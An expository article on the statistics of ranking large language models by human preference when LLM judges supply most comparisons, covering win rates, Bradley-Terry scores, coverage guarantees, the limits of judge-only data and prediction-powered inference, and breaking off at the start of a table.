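# Ranking and selecting by human preference when a model's preferences may differ: statistical guarantees and their cost

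## Target preferences, reference preferences and what a guarantee promises

Pairwise comparison ranks items by combining many judgments about which of two items is better. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s, and it is now a standard way to compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, because most open-ended requests have no single correct answer. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

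Human votes are slow and costly to collect, and even Arena has too few. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the top model's *rank set*, the positions that the data leave open for it, ran from 1st to 29th. So developers have a strong LLM make most of the comparisons. They then usually have a few hundred human comparisons and tens of thousands of model comparisons between several systems or candidate outputs, and they need a conclusion that holds for human preferences.

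The *target preferences* are the ones the conclusion is about, here those of a stated population of people on a stated population of prompts. The *reference preferences* are the cheaper ones used in their place, and the *judge* is the model that supplies them. The problem also arises outside LLMs. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a setting where one population of evaluators defines the ranking but is expensive to ask, while others give plentiful answers but may differ from it systematically.

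Ranking by the judge alone relies on the *alignment assumption* that reference and target preferences agree closely enough to give the same ranking. Two studies give reason to doubt it. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that one LLM judge agreed with people in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri et al., 2024) ranked 12 LLMs by GPT-4's comparisons and again by human ones, and the most likely position differed for 7 of the 12, including the top two. Newer judges may do better, but a user can't know that without asking people. The milder *weak-oracle assumption* is that the judge's errors are random flips with probability below one half, so that enough comparisons still reveal the target order.

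### Win rates, scores and ranks

An item's *win rate* is the probability that an evaluator prefers it to another item picked at random from those being compared. Suppose we are comparing three systems, A, B and C, and for now assume there are no ties.

| System | Win rate, people | Rank, people | Win rate, judge | Rank, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 1 | 0.54 | 2 |
| B | 0.52 | 2 | 0.61 | 1 |
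| C | 0.40 | 3 | 0.35 | 3 |

These figures could arise if people prefer A to B 54% of the time, A to C 62% and B to C 58%, which gives A a win rate of (0.54 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.58. The judge's corresponding percentages would be 45, 63 and 67. The judge correctly ranks C last and gets the direction right for two of the three pairs. But it understates A's win rate by 0.04 and overstates B's by 0.09, which is enough to swap the top two. A team that ships the judge's favourite ships B, although people prefer A. More comparisons by the same judge would not reveal the error, because they would only make the estimate of its 0.61 win rate for B more precise.

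The win rate gives each opponent equal weight because the opponent is picked at random. The raw share of wins can put the wrong system first when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose a platform collects 1,000 human votes, of which 100 compare A with B, 10 compare A with C, and 890 compare B with C. On average A wins about 60 of its 110 comparisons, or 55%, and B wins about 562 of its 990, or 57%. B has the higher share although people prefer A to both rivals, because most of B's comparisons are against C, the weakest system.

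The other common measure is the *Bradley-Terry score*, a strength β for each item such that the difference between two strengths fixes the probability that one beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Only differences between scores matter, so analysts usually make the scores sum to zero. In the example, the human scores are about 0.22 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.27 for C. The formula converts the gap of 0.17 between A and B back into a probability of 0.54.

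The two measures give the same order if every pair gets equal weight. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, includes a proof of this for maximum-likelihood scores when all models run on the same tasks, and the proof doesn't require the Bradley-Terry formula to be true. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) gives cases in which the orders reverse when the formula is false, though it ranks items by a different estimator, the long-run distribution of a Markov chain. Comparing some pairs more often than others can also distort the maximum-likelihood fit. Sargent and colleagues point out that when real preferences don't follow the formula, two platforms with the same users but different rules for choosing pairs can end up with different rankings, however many votes they collect. To avoid this, they define the target as the best-fitting scores over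 a fixed population of prompts, with equal weight on every pair, and then correct the data for how the pairs were chosen.

An item's *rank* is one plus the number of items strictly better than it. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of five political parties with support of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, whose ranks are 1, 4, 4, 2 and 2.

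### Why the target comes first

None of these quantities has a value until someone settles whose preferences count, and on what.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compare 28 models, and weighted the results to census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 10th among Britons aged 55 and over. Both ranks can be correct because they describe different groups' preferences, but a statistical guarantee applies to only one of them at a time.

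Prompts matter in the same way. According to *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), requests for SQL, the database query language, made up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so the overall ranking gives almost no information about which model writes the best SQL. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that Arena's rankings for mathematics and data processing differ sharply from its overall ranking. Rankings also change with the wording of the question. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, Grok 3 ranked 2nd on task performance and reasoning and 8th on communication style.

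The way a method counts ties can decide which model comes first. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three Arena data sets in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. Petrova and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, while Chatzi and colleagues count it as a win for neither. Suppose A wins 50% of its comparisons and ties 16%, while B wins 51% and ties 2%. A leads by 0.58 to 0.52 if a tie counts as half a win, but B leads by 0.51 to 0.50 if ties earn no credit.

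Tang and colleagues argue that a draw mostly reflects the prompt. Draws were more common on very easy prompts and on highly objective ones, and had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. Leaving draws out of the rating updates also improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1–3%. These findings are a good reason not to treat a draw as proof of equal ability. They don't settle which target to use, because a buyer who is happy with either of two answers may well want a tie to count as half a win. Given this evidence, evaluators should state their rule for ties and choose it before seeing the results.

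### Coverage and power

*Coverage* is the probability, over repeated samples, that a reported interval or set contains the true value. In a ranking, 95% coverage can apply to each item separately or to all items at once, which is called *simultaneous* coverage. If three items each have a separate 95% set, the probability that all three sets contain the truth can be as low as 85%, and it can fall further with more items. A claim about a whole leaderboard therefore needs simultaneous coverage.

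A procedure can achieve high coverage by reporting only vague results. If it always places each of three systems "somewhere between 1st and 3rd", it is never wrong. A useful procedure therefore also needs high *power*, the probability of certifying a difference that exists. If people compare A and B 100 times and the true preference for A is 54%, an ordinary 95% interval excludes an even split in A's favor only when A wins at least 60 comparisons, which happens about 13% of the time. Nearly all of the other 87% of such studies would end without a verdict, although A is better.

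The natural comparison for a method that adds judge data is the *human-only baseline*, the same analysis run on the human comparisons alone. This baseline already carries a guarantee, so the method has to keep the coverage and gain power. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is the main attempt to do so. It estimates from many model predictions and corrects for the error measured on a small human-labelled sample.

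### Three things a guarantee can be about

Methods that "guarantee agreement with human preferences" may be guaranteeing quite different things.

Some guarantees cover the whole ranking. Chatzi and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − α, the rank sets of all systems simultaneously contain their true positions, where α is an error level the user picks. Sargent and colleagues add two kinds of claim under the same α: orderings of pairs ("A ranks above C") and membership of the top k ("A is in the top two"). A user can then draw any number of such claims from one analysis, and the probability that at least one is false stays at or below α, at least in large samples.

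Someone who only has to choose one system can accept a weaker guarantee. In *best-arm identification*, a problem from the theory of sequential experiments, the procedure samples until it can name one item, which must be the best with probability at least 1 − δ. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this form for costly rewards that come paired with a cheap proxy score. The proxy's average may be far from the reward's, as long as the two rise and fall together. A looser version of the guarantee accepts any item within ε of the best. In the running example, B trails A by 0.06, so naming B would count as a success with ε = 0.07. Neither version guarantees anything about the order of the remaining items.

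The third kind concerns single judgments. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let the judge abstain when its confidence is low and bound the error rate among the judgments that it does make:

P(judge agrees with people | judge's confidence passes the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of a small set of human-labelled calibration cases, which fixes the threshold. α is the tolerated rate of disagreement, and δ is the risk that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold at which disagreement exceeds α. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pursue the same kind of guarantee for a judge that picks among many candidate responses, where its confidence becomes a poorer guide to the risk of disagreement.

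A guarantee of the third kind doesn't imply one of the first. Even if 90% of the accepted judgments match people's, the ranking built from them can be wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 1,000 comparisons of A and B, of which people prefer A in 540 and B in 460. Agreement of 90% allows 100 errors. If all 100 fall on cases where people chose A, the judge reports 440 wins for A and 560 for B, so the order is wrong even though the guarantee holds. The ranking depends on whether errors favor one option over the other, and a bound on their total number doesn't show that.

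The target also differs, because Jung and colleagues compare the judge with the majority of annotators on each case, whereas a win rate counts individual preferences. If 60% of people prefer A to B on every prompt, A's win rate over B is 0.60, but A gets the majority label every time.

A certificate that A ranks first can be correct even when people prefer B's answer on 46% of prompts, so it doesn't show that people prefer A's answer on any particular prompt.

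### How large a sample, and how was it drawn?

A *finite-sample* guarantee holds at the sample size the user has. An *asymptotic* guarantee holds in the limit as the sample grows, and at any given size it is an approximation of unknown quality. For example, if people prefer A in 20 comparisons out of 20, the usual formula, which relies on the sample mean being roughly normal, gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 1 to 1. The exact binomial interval runs from 0.83 to 1. The usual formula can also be inaccurate when results are less extreme. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time at 100 cases.

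The guarantees of Chatzi and colleagues and of Sargent and colleagues are asymptotic. Jung and colleagues' guarantee is finite-sample, because the number of disagreements among the accepted calibration cases follows a binomial distribution exactly. The stronger finite-sample guarantee often requires wider confidence sets, but not always. When Bazylik and colleagues ranked Australian parties from survey data for Greater Melbourne, their finite-sample set for the Greens contained only 4th place, while the asymptotic set ran from 3rd to 7th.

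A guarantee is *distribution-free* if it is valid whatever the distribution of preferences and whatever the judge's errors, given a condition on how the data were sampled. This is separate from whether the guarantee holds in finite samples. Chatzi and colleagues assume nothing about how people's preferences are distributed or how well the judge matches them, but their result is asymptotic. Ma and colleagues have a finite-sample result, but they assume that rewards and proxy scores follow a joint normal distribution, which a single vote for A or B can't do. Zhou and colleagues assume that the Bradley-Terry formula holds for people and that each judge's biases carry over from old systems to new ones. These assumptions let them rank a system that no person has yet compared with anything.

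A distribution-free guarantee is most vulnerable in its assumption about how the data are sampled. Chatzi and colleagues assume that prompts and comparisons are independent draws from fixed distributions. Many finite-sample methods require only *exchangeability*, meaning that calibration cases and new cases could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Sargent and colleagues let the choice of the next pair depend on earlier votes, but the platform must know how likely it was to choose each pair, and prompts must still come from one fixed population.

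Real data can violate these conditions. The Arena data that Chatzi and colleagues started from hold 33,481 comparisons by 13,383 people, about 2.5 each, and votes by the same person are unlikely to be independent. The voters also wrote their own prompts, and someone with money at stake could vote to favour a particular model. A formally valid 95% set from such data covers the ranking for the people who visited the site and the prompts they typed there. A hospital's staff or a bank's customers may rank the systems differently if they don't resemble those visitors, and collecting more votes from the same site wouldn't show whether their rankings differ.

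## What reference preferences can establish on their own

More comparisons by the same judge give a more precise estimate of its preferences, but they don't bring those preferences closer to people's. Anyone who reports a human ranking from judge data alone therefore needs an assumption about how the judge's preferences relate to people's.

The table lists five such assumptions, roughly from strongest to weakest, though a stronger one doesn't always imply the next.

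| Assumption | What it provides | Can judge data alone refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's preference probabilities equal people's | Judge votes count as extra human votes, so every estimate and interval carries over | Not with one judge |
| The judge's win rates put the items in the same order as people's (the alignment assumption) | The ranking, but not the size of any gap | Not with one judge |
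| Each of the judge's win rates lies within a known distance B of the human one | The order of any two items that the judge separates by more than 2B | Only if two judges' win rates for one item differ by more than 2B |
| The judge's errors are random flips with probability below one half (the weak-oracle assumption) | The direction of each pair | Only if the analyst states the flip rate in advance |
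| Each judge follows a formula with its own reliability parameter | The ranking, a weight for each judge, and confidence intervals | The formula, yes; its link to human preferences, no |

A single judge's data can't refute either of the first two assumptions, because whatever preference probabilities a judge produces, some population of people could have the same ones. If a second judge ranks the items differently, at least one of the two is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

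An error matters only insofar as it differs between items. Write bᵢ for the judge's win rate for item i minus the human one. Then

judge's gap between A and B = human gap + (b_A − b_B)

In the running example the judge's gap is 0.06 + (−0.04 − 0.09) = −0.07, so the order reverses.

If we knew that each of the judge's win rates was off by at most 0.09, biases of opposite sign could still create a false gap of up to 0.18 between two systems. The judge's win rates put A ahead of C by 0.19 and B ahead of C by 0.26, so they would establish that C is last, though not which of A and B is better. This would help a team that wants to drop weak systems early, but only human comparisons can show that the 0.09 bound is right.

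### How much agreement the order requires

Developers often justify a judge by its rate of agreement with people. Suppose people prefer A to B 52% of the time and the judge agrees with them on 80% of comparisons. If its errors are independent flips, it prefers A whenever people do and it doesn't err, or people prefer B and it does:

0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.512

The judge still ranks the two in the same order as people do. In general, if people prefer A with probability p and the judge reverses their preference with probability q, it prefers A with probability q + (1 − 2q)p. This multiplies the margin over 50% by 1 − 2q, here 0.6, and keeps its sign as long as q is below one half. A smaller margin takes more judge comparisons to detect, which is acceptable when each one costs almost nothing.

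If all the errors favour B instead, as in the earlier case of 1,000 accepted judgments, the judge prefers A 52 − 20 = 32% of the time, although its agreement rate is still 80%.

To get the general bound, let a be the share of comparisons in which people choose A and the judge chooses B, and let b be the share in which the reverse happens. If people prefer A with probability p, the judge prefers A with probability p − a + b. For a given total disagreement d = a + b, this is lowest when a = d and b = 0, which gives p − d. So agreement of 1 − d guarantees that the judge also prefers A only if p − d is above one half. At 80% agreement, people would have to prefer A more than 70% of the time.

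A user who sees only the judge's preferences can apply the same bound in reverse. If the judge prefers A in a share s of comparisons, people prefer A in at least s − d, so s must exceed one half plus d to guarantee that most human preferences favor A. One judge in the previous section agreed with people in 68.34% of comparisons. If that rate applied to this pair, the judge would have to prefer A in more than 81.66% of comparisons to guarantee the order.

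With more than two items, an error of up to d on every pair can shift the gap between two win rates by up to 2d. A and B in the running example are 0.06 apart, so a judge is certain to rank them correctly only if it agrees with people on more than 97% of comparisons for every pair. Disagreement among people can make that level of agreement unattainable. If each vote between A and B independently had a 54% chance of favouring A, even a judge that always chose A would agree with only 54% of the votes.

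The random-flip assumption preserves the order because it makes the errors cancel, but the known errors of LLM judges often don't cancel. For example, a judge that favours long answers regardless of their correctness will err mostly in favour of the system that writes longer answers.

Even random flips can change a ranking if some pairs are harder for the judge than others. In the running example, humans prefer A to B 54% of the time, A to C 62%, and B to C 58%. If the judge randomly flips 40% of the comparisons that involve A and no others, it prefers A to B 50.8% of the time, A to C 52.4%, and B to C 58%. It still gets the direction of every pair right, but A's win rate is now 0.516 and B's is 0.536, so B ranks first. To recover the order of the win rates, the flip rate has to be the same for every pair, which is a much stronger condition than a rate below one half.

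The additional comparisons must also cover new cases, because repeating a query helps only if the judge's errors are independent each time. A judge that marks down terse answers will probably make the same error on the tenth query as on the first, and ten identical verdicts contain no more information than one. Repeated queries can still partially test a claimed error rate. If an analyst claims that 20% of the verdicts are fresh random flips, the judge should contradict itself on about 32% of repeated pairs of queries (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If it almost never does, the claim is wrong. A 20% flip rate also implies that the judge prefers any item over another between 20% and 80% of the time, which judge data can test.

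### Identical judge data, different best item

Without any assumption about the judge's errors, no amount of its data can identify the best item. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a manager choosing among service configurations, such as rules for routing customer calls. An LLM judge scores the transcript of each case between 0 and 1 for around a cent, while a human review reveals the true score for about 20 cents. The judge's bias may vary in any way by configuration and by case.

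Their theorem shows that for any procedure that uses no human reviews, there are two possible worlds in which the judge's data have the same distribution but the best configuration differs. In at least one of those worlds, the procedure picks the wrong configuration with probability at least one half.

The proof needs only two options and two possible worlds. In both worlds, the judge's score for each option is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. In the first world, option 1 has a true score of 0.2 when the judge gives 0 and 1.0 when it gives 1, for a mean of 0.6. Option 2 has true scores of 0 and 0.8 in the same two cases, for a mean of 0.4. The second world swaps the two options, so option 2 is better. Because the judge's scores have the same distribution in both worlds, a procedure that uses only those scores must pick option 1 with the same probability, r, in both. It errs with probability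 1 − r in the first world and r in the second, and at least one of these is one half or more. Choosing adaptively which option to score next, or when to stop, doesn't help, because the next score has the same distribution in both worlds whatever has happened so far.

The argument carries over to pairwise preferences, even when the judge has a high agreement rate. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 90% of comparisons, and prefers A on half of the prompts and B on the other half. People might prefer A wherever the judge does and on a fifth of the remaining prompts, in which case they prefer A 60% of the time. Or they might prefer B wherever the judge does and on a fifth of the remaining prompts, in which case they prefer A only 40% of the time.

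Using a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem. If we replace the single score in the proof with the list of all the judges' scores, the two worlds remain indistinguishable as long as the joint distribution of those lists is the same in both.

The theorem describes a worst case, so most real judges may still rank most systems correctly. It implies that a distribution-free guarantee about human preferences needs at least some human data. Methods that use no human data must make assumptions about which combinations of human and judge preferences are possible. Ao and colleagues note that earlier work on choosing the best option with the help of easily obtained approximations often assumed that the approximation was unbiased, or that its bias was known or bounded.

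Correcting a judge for a known type of bias is another such restriction, though users may not recognise it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that this correction faces an impossibility long known in psychometrics, and that analysts still report the correction as if they had estimated it from data.

Length is a simple example. If A's answers are always longer than B's by the same amount, the judge may prefer A's answers for their quality or for their length, and an analyst can't tell which from the judge's data. If length varies among each system's own answers, an analyst can estimate how much the judge rewards it. But removing that whole effect assumes that people don't value length at all, and they may well value it when a longer answer is more complete.

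### Scores with two levels and with three

Some mild, plausible assumptions are enough to determine a ranking. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) study when judges' scores determine the true ranking, given unlimited judge data and no human scores. Each answer has a true score on a fixed scale, and a judge scores it on the same scale, with errors. They make two main assumptions. *Constancy* requires that the judge's error rates, given the true score, be the same for every system. *Monotonicity* requires that the judge be less likely to give the lowest score as the true score rises.

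With two levels, correct and incorrect, these assumptions are enough. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the incorrect ones. A system that is right on a share π of the questions then receives "correct" verdicts on a share

f + (t − f)π

of them. This increases with π whenever t exceeds f, so the system with more "correct" verdicts is the better one, even if nobody knows t or f. For example, a weak judge with t = 0.7 and f = 0.4 gives "correct" verdicts to 64% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, and to 58% of those from a system that is right 60% of the time. The same verdicts could come from a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, in which case the systems are right about 57% and 47% of the time. The judge's data don't determine the true accuracies, but they do determine the order.

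The result still depends on t exceeding f. Judge data can't confirm that, because a judge that preferred incorrect answers would produce the same verdicts if the systems' true accuracies were in the opposite order. Identifying the ranking doesn't require full constancy. Two judges and four systems are enough if each judge is consistent towards every system except itself.

With three or more levels, the ranking is no longer identifiable in general, even with perfect constancy and any number of judges. An example with invented numbers shows why. Systems X and Y answer mathematics problems, and a judge grades each answer as wrong, partly correct (worth half a point) or correct. It always grades wrong and correct answers accurately, but it marks some partly correct ones as wrong.

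| | Judge's grades: wrong / partly / correct | True grades if the judge fails 10% of partly correct answers | Mean | True grades if it fails 40% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 36% / 54% / 10% | 30% / 60% / 10% | 0.40 | 0% / 90% / 10% | 0.55 |
| Y | 47% / 18% / 35% | 45% / 20% / 35% | 0.45 | 35% / 30% / 35% | 0.50 |

Y is better if the judge fails 10% of the partly correct answers, and X is better if it fails 40%. The judge's grades are identical in the two cases, and it treats both systems alike. A harsher judge underrates X more than Y because X has more partly correct answers.

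Vossler and colleagues prove the general result geometrically. Each system is a point inside a triangle whose corners represent the judge's typical grades for each true score. Many triangles of different shapes enclose the same points, and some of them reverse the order of the systems.

Merging the levels into two wouldn't solve the problem. If we count partly correct answers as acceptable, the judge rejects more of X's acceptable answers than of Y's, because more of X's are only partly correct. Its error rates then differ between the systems, which violates constancy.

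A pairwise preference without ties has two levels, but the favourable result applies to a direct comparison of A and B only if the judge errs equally often whether people prefer A or B. This constancy condition is the random-flip assumption again, and it fails if people's reasons for preferring A are subtle and their reasons for preferring B are obvious.

Vossler and colleagues respond to this uncertainty with a Bayesian model, whose prior distribution specifies how far the judge may depart from constancy and how accurate it may be. They tested it on 19 systems with two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which they chose for being relatively weak. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the model's 95% intervals contained a system's true rank about 85% of the time, compared with 72% for intervals made by resampling the judges' average scores. Coverage fell short of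 95% even though the theory is favourable in this case, probably because real judges satisfy constancy only approximately. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems with three grades, coverage rose from 56% to 90% when the model allowed large departures from constancy instead of assuming it. The true grades in that test came from an LLM judge that could see the reference solution.

### Models of each judge's reliability

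A team with several judges can try to estimate from their comparisons how much weight each one deserves. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one parameter per judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(βᵢ − βⱼ))

A judge with a large γ reacts strongly to small differences in strength, while one with γ near zero chooses almost at random. Fitting all the strengths and γ values together gives noisy judges less weight and uses no human votes. The data determine the strengths up to a constant shift and a common scale factor, as long as at least two items differ in strength and every judge has some chance of comparing every pair.

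That scale factor can be negative. If we reverse the sign of every strength and every γ, their products stay the same and so does every probability in the model. A panel that ranks the items as people do and a panel that ranks them exactly backwards therefore fit equally well. Xu and colleagues choose between the two by convention, requiring every γ to be positive. They caution that γ measures a judge's sensitivity to the ranking the model has learned, not objective correctness.

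Judge data can refute the formula itself, which requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C. The judge in the running example prefers A to B 45% of the time and B to C 67% of the time. From these rates the formula predicts that it will prefer A to C 62.4% of the time, and the actual figure is 63%. This judge would pass almost any test of internal consistency, even though it ranks the wrong system first.

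The experiments show that weighting judges can help. Xu and colleagues had ten LLM judges compare answers from 20 older models on Chatbot Arena and measured the rank correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.9955 with weighted judges and 0.9699 with equal weights. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. But its score of 0.728 was barely above Claude-v1's 0.725, and their confidence intervals nearly coincided, so the judges didn't clearly settle which model came first. The 20 models also ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which makes much of the order easy to recover.

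In another test, with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. Both correlations are with the ranking that the same weighted model produces when fitted to all the judge data. The gain therefore shows that the method uses judge comparisons more efficiently, but is not evidence about human preferences.

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) fit a similar model to the probabilities that judges assign to each option, rather than to their votes. They used eight small open-weight models to rank 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.451 when they averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.494 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and 0.505 with a reliability parameter for each judge. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 with the ordinary fit, but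 finding out which judge is best requires human scores, which the panel does not need.

The estimated weights reflect consistency more closely than accuracy. Qian and colleagues count how often a judge contradicts itself by preferring one item to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Across the eight judges, the weights correlated at 0.90 with freedom from such cycles and at 0.72 with agreement with human scores. Consistency is a reasonable sign of quality when the main problem is noise but a poor one when it is bias, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle. They acknowledge that, without ground truth, no method can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

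*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets judges differ in both what they favour and how noisy they are. In its model, a judge's score for an item is the panel's consensus score multiplied by that judge's sensitivity, plus a deviation that follows a few patterns shared across judges. To make this split unique, the model requires the sensitivities to average 1, the deviations to cancel out across the panel, and the patterns of deviation to be unrelated to the consensus. These conditions define the consensus as the panel's average score, so the consensus depends on who is on the panel.

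In their own example, three judges compare three pieces of code. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert ranks them A, B, C, while two general-purpose judges rank them B, A, C. Pooling the votes gives A only a 31% chance of beating B, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong conclusion, that B is better, look more certain. A single reliability parameter per judge can't represent the disagreement either.

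The richer model recovers the expert's separate ranking, but its consensus still puts B first. Replacing one of the general-purpose judges with a second expert wouldn't change that, because the remaining general-purpose judge prefers B much more strongly than the experts prefer A. Knowing that the expert is the judge to follow requires information from outside the data.

Yu and colleagues also tested how adding one heavily biased source to a panel affects its ranking. The added source systematically favoured a fixed group of systems and supplied about as many comparisons as the whole original panel. Yu and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between the new and original rankings.

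| Data set | Model with sensitivity and deviations | Model with sensitivity only |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 |
| In-house data | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The richer model did better on the three public data sets, but the new ranking was much like the original only on UltraFeedback. The authors say the method isn't meant to certify rankings when a panel may be adversarial. An ordinary panel could have a milder version of the same problem if several of its judges came from one developer and shared a preference for that developer's systems.

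### When judge data alone are a reasonable basis

Reference preferences most clearly establish an order on their own when the gap between candidates is large. If the margin is wide enough, the bound on agreement guarantees that human preferences give the same order. Vossler and colleagues likewise point out that some systems' scores differ so much that their order holds under any plausible assumption about the judge. Dropping the weakest third of a long list of candidates may therefore need no human votes.

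Judges also tend to apply the same standard to every system when answers are easy to score objectively, as with arithmetic or extracting a date from a document. Their errors are more likely to cancel when the items resemble each other. For example, a judge's stylistic biases have little effect on a comparison between two versions of one system that write at the same length and in the same format. The assumption is much weaker when systems with different styles are compared on essay writing, or when the judge comes from the same family as one of the candidates. Vossler and colleagues exclude such comparisons from their main analysis, and Xu and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several model families.

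An analyst who has only judge data can still report how much bias would overturn each conclusion. In the running example, a difference in bias of 0.07 between A and B is enough to reverse the judge's ranking of the two, while moving C out of last place would take a difference of at least 0.19. Readers can then consider whether a bias that large is plausible for this judge and these systems, and a few hundred human comparisons of similar systems may give a rough answer.

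## Correcting reference preferences with a small human sample

If people and the judge evaluate the same random sample of cases, the difference between their average verdicts estimates the judge's bias. An analyst can then subtract this estimate from the judge's average on a much larger sample. This is how prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates a human win rate without assuming anything about the judge's errors.

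### Why the judge's errors cancel

Suppose we want system B's human win rate, θ. Each case consists of a prompt, B's answer, and the answer of an opponent picked at random. Let Y be 1 if a person prefers B's answer and 0 if not, and let f be the judge's verdict on the same scale. We have n cases with both Y and f, and N other cases with f alone. The estimate is

θ̂ = (average of λf on the N cases) − (average of λf − Y on the n cases)

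The weight λ determines how much the judge counts. At λ = 1, the estimator is the original form of PPI, which *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls a difference estimator. At λ = 0, it is the human-only baseline. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced the weight because the original form can do worse than human data alone.

To see that θ̂ targets the human win rate, let μ be the judge's own win rate for B over the whole population of cases. The first average has an expected value of λμ and the second λμ − θ, so

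E[θ̂] = λμ − (λμ − θ) = θ

The judge's win rate cancels regardless of how often the judge errs, in which direction, or on which prompts. The estimate would stay centred on θ even if the judge always picked B or always picked the longer answer.

The derivation requires both samples to come from the same population of cases. The easiest way to ensure this is to choose the cases for human labelling at random from the full pool. If people label only the easy prompts, the correction removes the judge's bias on those prompts but may leave much of its bias on hard ones. The judge must also be the same model with the same instructions on both samples, and it must not be tuned on the labels used to measure its bias. Comparisons chosen based on earlier votes also need the correction that Sargent and colleagues apply.

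In the running example, people's win rate for B is 0.52 and the judge's is 0.61. Suppose the judge prefers B in 61% of a large sample of 10,000 cases, and 400 further cases have both kinds of verdict:

| | Judge prefers B | Judge prefers opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers B | 171 | 33 | 204 |
| Person prefers opponent | 69 | 127 | 196 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

On these cases the judge's average is 0.60 and people's is 0.51. With full weight, the estimate is 0.61 − (0.60 − 0.51) = 0.52.

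The same estimate can be written as the human average plus an adjustment:

θ̂ = 0.51 + λ(0.61 − 0.60)

The judge preferred B slightly less often on the labelled cases than on the large sample. This suggests that, by chance, the labelled sample contains a few too many cases on which B does badly, so PPI raises the human figure. At full weight, PPI adds the whole 0.01 difference, which is too much if the judge's verdicts are only loosely related to people's.

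### How much weight the judge should get

The two samples are independent, so the variance of the estimate is the sum of two parts:

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y − λf)/n + λ²Var(f)/N

Expanding the first part gives

Var(θ̂) = [Var(Y) − 2λCov(Y, f) + λ²Var(f)(1 + n/N)] / n

This is a quadratic in λ, and it is smallest at

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / (Var(f)(1 + n/N))

If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, the variance at λ* is

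Var(Y)/n × (1 − r²N/(N + n))

The factor in brackets is the ratio to the human-only variance. It never exceeds 1, and it depends on the judge only through r.

The counts in the table give a correlation of about 0.5 and variances close to 0.25 for both people and the judge. With those round figures, the human-only standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025. Giving the judge full weight raises it to 0.0255, because the judge-human difference varies as much from case to case as the human votes do, and the large sample adds a little error. The optimal weight is 0.125 / (0.25 × 1.04) = 0.48, which reduces the standard error to 0.0218.

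The estimate with the optimal weight is 0.515, with a 95% interval from 0.472 to 0.558. The human votes alone give an interval from 0.461 to 0.559. About 127 more human votes would have given the same gain in precision.

A badly weighted judge can therefore be worse than no judge. Because the variance is quadratic in λ, the judge helps only if its weight lies between zero and twice the optimum. Twice the optimum is 0.96 here, so full weight (λ = 1) is slightly too high. The next table shows how this depends on the judge's quality, for the same sample sizes, when people are evenly split and the judge errs equally often in both directions. In that case, r is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The human-only standard error is 0.025 in every row.

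| Agreement with people | r | Standard error, full weight | Optimal weight | Standard error, optimal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.0357 | 0 | 0.0250 |
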